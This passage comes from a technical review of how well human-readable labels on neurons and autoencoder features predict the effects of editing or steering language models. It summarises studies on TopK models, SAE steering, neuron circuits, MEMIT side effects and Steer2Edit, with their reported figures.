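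When the researchers replaced the lists for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every STEM layer, the model completed "The capital of Spain is" with "Berlin". They also made it describe Prague in response to a prompt about the United States, although the two country names have different numbers of tokens. This is good evidence that the lists influence the answer, but the new answers are wrong for the country in the prompt. A permanent swap would affect every sentence that mentions Spain, not just one fact.

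Sadhukhan and colleagues report no success rate over a set of edits and no measurement of side effects. The accuracy gains in their paper come from the architecture, without any edits. For example, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 55.8% to 56.6% in the larger of their two model sizes.

### Raising one neuron in a sparse model

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only the 64 largest values in the output of each layer except the last two, and set the other values to zero. Their "neurons" are the individual coordinates of these outputs. They labelled some neurons by hand, based on the tokens that activated each one most, then added a constant to one neuron's activation at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time".

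Raising the "work" neuron produced a story about a power plant and engines, and raising the "number" neuron produced a jumble of number words. The labels predicted the subject of the text fairly well, but the edits could make the text incoherent. The evidence is one sample for each of four neurons, with no comparison to random neurons and no test of accuracy after the edits.

Unlike Oskin's model, these models also lost accuracy on some tests because of the change in architecture. The largest scored 32.6% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing would give about 25%. A conventional model with the same number of layers and the same width scored 64.1%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the largest model scored 27.9% and the conventional one 37.5%. The two scored within 4 percentage points of each other on three other tests.

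## Why a correct label can fail to predict what an edit does

Takahashi and colleagues raised a neuron labeled "number". It was active on numbers, as its label suggested, but raising it produced a jumble of number words. An accurate label can fail to predict what an edit does for at least four reasons. Labels usually describe what activates a neuron, whereas an edit acts through what the neuron outputs. Other neurons may be able to produce the same answer. The place where information can be read from a network may not be the best place to change it. Finally, a label doesn't indicate how strong the edit should be.

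### Detecting a concept and producing it

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) introduced the term "predict/control discrepancy". It argues that a network may represent one concept with several vectors, and that these could affect the output differently. A vector useful for predicting the network's behaviour might therefore be poor for controlling it.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured how well several kinds of readable feature control four language models. They gave the models 210 open-ended prompts and tried to make each response mention one of ten topics, such as coffee or yoga. An attempt succeeded if the topic word appeared in the response. They tested autoencoder features, steering vectors, probes (linear classifiers trained to recognise a topic) and the logit lens, which treats each word's output direction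 as a feature labelled with that word.

The clearest example is the probes, which recognised their topics with 100% accuracy on test sentences. But adding their directions to the activations took much larger changes than the logit lens needed for reasonable success. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned incidental properties of the training sentences. They blame the autoencoder features' weak results on inaccurate labels. One feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes represented beans, so raising it only sometimes produced coffee.

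The logit lens and a variant of it generally worked best, with success rates of about 50% to 60% when the text stayed nearly as coherent as normal. But the test is biased towards them, because it checks for a word and the logit lens directly raises that word's score. None of the interventions worked consistently on religious language, gendered language or French. Asking for the topic in the prompt generally worked better than any of the interventions.

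A feature can also have an accurate label and still push the output toward something the label doesn't describe. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that is strongly active on the word "primary". Raising it to high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". This makes sense for a model trained to predict the next word, because recognising "primary" is useful mainly for predicting what follows it.

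Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the relationship more broadly by training 90 autoencoders on three language models and scoring each autoencoder on interpretability and steering. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature. The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of ratings for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, so a very low rating on any of the three pulls the whole score down.

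The rank correlation between the autoencoders' description scores and their steering scores was 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). If two autoencoders differ on both scores, the one with the better descriptions is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest (0.54) among autoencoders with the fewest active features and disappeared among those with the most. These figures compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show how far an editor can trust the label of a single feature.

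Selecting features by their effect on the output improved steering much more. The table gives average steering scores.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| selected by output score, from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| selected by change in the model's confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The last row is Wang and colleagues' own method, which raises each feature and measures how much the probabilities of the most likely next words change. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The method also tries several groups of features and keeps the one that steers best, which may inflate its results.

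Wang and colleagues also conclude that interpretability stops mattering once an editor has selected effective features, because the correlation falls to −0.07. But that correlation is with the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score, so it doesn't show that labels are useless among effective features. An autoencoder that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but is still better for steering.

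The best response to this first explanation is to describe a feature's effect on the model's output as well as the inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions combining both kinds of evidence did best overall. When they compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 autoencoder features, 41% of the pairs were similar, 23% were complementary and 13% were unrelated. In the remaining 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. They compared only descriptions that had passed both of their tests, so unrelated pairs are probably more common in practice.

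Output descriptions are also unreliable. For feed-forward units, the best descriptions matched the text that the unit produced only 45% to 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains that the words a unit promotes often include random ones, and uses a language model to filter them out. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) still prompts its labelling model by default to rely mainly on what activates a feature, because the promoted words can be noisy.

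### Several groups of neurons can change the same answer

Removing a correctly labelled neuron may have little effect if another component takes over. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites two earlier examples. In one, backup attention heads took over when researchers switched off the main ones. In the other, known as the Hydra effect, later layers compensated for components removed from earlier layers.

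Yavuz's experiments follow up a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the answer changed to "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The group's label correctly identifies the subject, but an editor might have expected the model to forget the film rather than name another of its characters.

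To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough for him to test all 4,096 subsets of each. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he overwrote the neurons' activations at the last token of the prompt with their values when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer flips if the model then prefers "Simba", the intermediate answer, to "Scar".

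| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped answers for which two separate subsets each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

A few neurons were usually enough to flip an answer, and for 17 of the 28 flipped answers, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it. Such separate subsets were more common when the answer had a small lead over the alternative (13 of 15 answers) than when it had a large one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so the difference needs confirming on new questions.

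Two separate subsets of neurons can each upset an answer without either being able to replace the other. If neurons in a group compensated for each other, changing two together should have a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. Yavuz found that combined effects were typically about 80% of that sum, so there is little sign of compensation within these groups. But he chose neurons mainly for their individual effects. A neuron that others can compensate for has little effect when changed alone, so this method would tend to miss it.

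An editor can use any group of neurons that keeps working on new inputs, even if other groups would also work. When Yavuz reworded a question, the ranking of neuron subsets by effect stayed nearly the same (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). But on other questions, the same neurons typically reduced the correct answer's lead by only 9% to 18%, whereas on the original question they more than reversed it. This specificity limits side effects, but it also suggests that correcting one answer this way would do little to fix other mistakes.

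### Where a fact shows up and where to edit it

Many editing methods start by locating where a model stores a fact. Causal tracing, for example, garbles the subject of a question and then restores the original activations in one part of the network at a time. If the right answer returns, that part seems to store the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that how well an edit worked was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing located the fact. ROME and MEMIT, two methods that rewrite feed-forward weights, could change facts by editing layers 4 to 9 even when tracing located the facts in other layers. The result held for other ways of locating facts, other editing methods and other models.

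One possible reason is that an edit doesn't have to change the stored fact. It can insert a new answer anywhere along the path to the output, as long as later layers pass it on. But this finding is about which layer to edit, and the choice of neurons can still matter, as it did when Dai and colleagues replaced facts in BERT.

An edit in a well-chosen place can also change more than the editor intended. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined MEMIT, an editing method based on evidence that the model's state at the subject's name triggers recall of facts about that subject. MEMIT changes the middle layers so that the subject's usual state produces a new state, which leads to the new answer. If the edit changes a person's birthplace to Oslo, the model is meant to answer "Oslo" when asked where this person was born, but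 the edit is also consistent with answering "Oslo" whenever this person comes up.

The cruder rule explains much of the edited models' behavior. When Ye and colleagues asked them about a different relation, such as the person's profession in this example, the models often gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
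| Same subject, different relation: before editing | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Same subject, different relation: after editing | 72.9% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Different subject, same relation: before editing | 10.4% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| Different subject, same relation: after editing | 18.3% | 21.2% | 18.6% |

Ye and colleagues explain that an edit request fixes the model's output only for the text in the request. Many sets of weights satisfy the request equally well but behave differently on other questions, and small details of the method can determine which set the edit produces. An improved version of MEMIT adds three groups of constraints to reduce unintended changes on other questions. Ye and colleagues outperformed it on every measure by keeping the original MEMIT and reducing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01.

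Ye and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about editing. When they asked edited models multi-step questions in an ordinary chat, rather than asking them to complete a piece of text as most earlier tests did, the models often reasoned correctly from the new fact. A language model rated the answers' agreement with the new facts at 55 to 66 out of 100 after editing with ROME, compared with 3 to 6 before. These scores cover only multi-step questions, so they don't show whether the spillover to other relations also shrinks in a chat.

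### Too weak, then too strong

An edit can be too weak to change any answers, or so strong that it changes answers it should leave alone. Suppose an edit of strength c adds 0.5c to the right answer's score on the faulty inputs. The neuron is also weakly active on other inputs, where the edit adds 0.05c to a wrong answer's score. If the right answer trails by 2.0 on the faulty inputs, the edit corrects none of them until c exceeds 4. At that strength, the wrong answer's score on the other inputs has risen by 0.2, so the edit breaks only answers with a smaller lead than that. At c = 20 the rise is 1.0, which can break many more answers. A label may help an editor guess the direction of the change, but these score margins determine which strengths are useful.

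Bhalla and colleagues plotted success against the size of the edit, measured as the change in the activation vector divided by the vector's original length. With each method, success rose and then levelled off, while very strong edits made the text repetitive. In examples from Gemma-2-2B, an edit of size 0.6 with the logit lens produced a sensible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica, which scored 7 for coherence, while an edit of size 0.7 produced little but the word "yoga" and scored 3. Overly strong edits with autoencoder features, probes and steering vectors made the models repeat phrases unrelated to yoga.

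Some features may not steer a model at any reasonable strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features that had already shown at least a small effect on the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of these features in layer 20 and 46% in layer 36 did not steer the model at any tested strength.

Choosing the steering strength by experiment can't make up for a poor choice of feature. Wang and colleagues tried six strengths for each concept, picked the best using five instructions and tested it on five others. Without feature selection, the steering scores still averaged only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2.

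Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead calculate a separate strength for each neuron and attention head. They start with a steering vector v for the desired behaviour, calculated from a layer's outputs. For each neuron, g is the cosine of the angle between v and the neuron's average contribution. The size of the edit is

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and α controls how many components remain unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a neuron with g = 0.5 gets an edit of size 1.0, while one with g = 0.1 gets none. The method makes these changes permanently in the weights. At equal performance on other tasks, it did better than the best method of steering activations by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. Someone still has to choose ρ and α, which set the overall strength.

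### What a label adds to a measured effect

Steer2Edit needs no labels, and neither does *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026), which studies models that process images and text. Its method ranks neurons by how much each one pushes the output towards the right answer, then learns a multiplier for each chosen neuron. This improved performance on all four tasks tested. The method avoids ranking neurons by activation because a highly active neuron may suppress the right answer or add information that later attention heads ignore.

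If we can find useful neurons by measuring their effects, a label has to add information that those measurements don't provide. Labels are most valuable when we can't use the available data to distinguish a good reason for an answer from a bad one. For example, Marks and colleagues had to interpret their features to tell which were about gender and which were about profession, because the two were linked in their biased set of biographies.

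Checking what a neuron responds to can also keep us from misreading its effect. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B because zeroing them had a large effect on questions about capital cities. Zeroing the whole group reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the group had a similar effect on reworded and new questions, so these looked like capital-city neurons. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The activations had been nearly the same for every question, so the neurons contributed about the same amount to every answer and apparently carried no information about any particular city.

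A label such as "Bible verses" can also help researchers choose which side effects to test, whereas a large measured effect on number comparisons doesn't help with that choice. The tests will be incomplete if the neuron has other meanings that the label leaves out.

One could measure how much labels contribute by choosing neurons with equally large effects and comparing edits to those with relevant labels against edits to those with irrelevant ones. The closest existing test is the study in which volunteers pruned concepts from image classifiers and clearly outperformed random pruning from the same lists. However, those volunteers knew both the concept each unit was meant to detect and the class it supported, whereas an ordinary neuron's label usually covers only what activates it.
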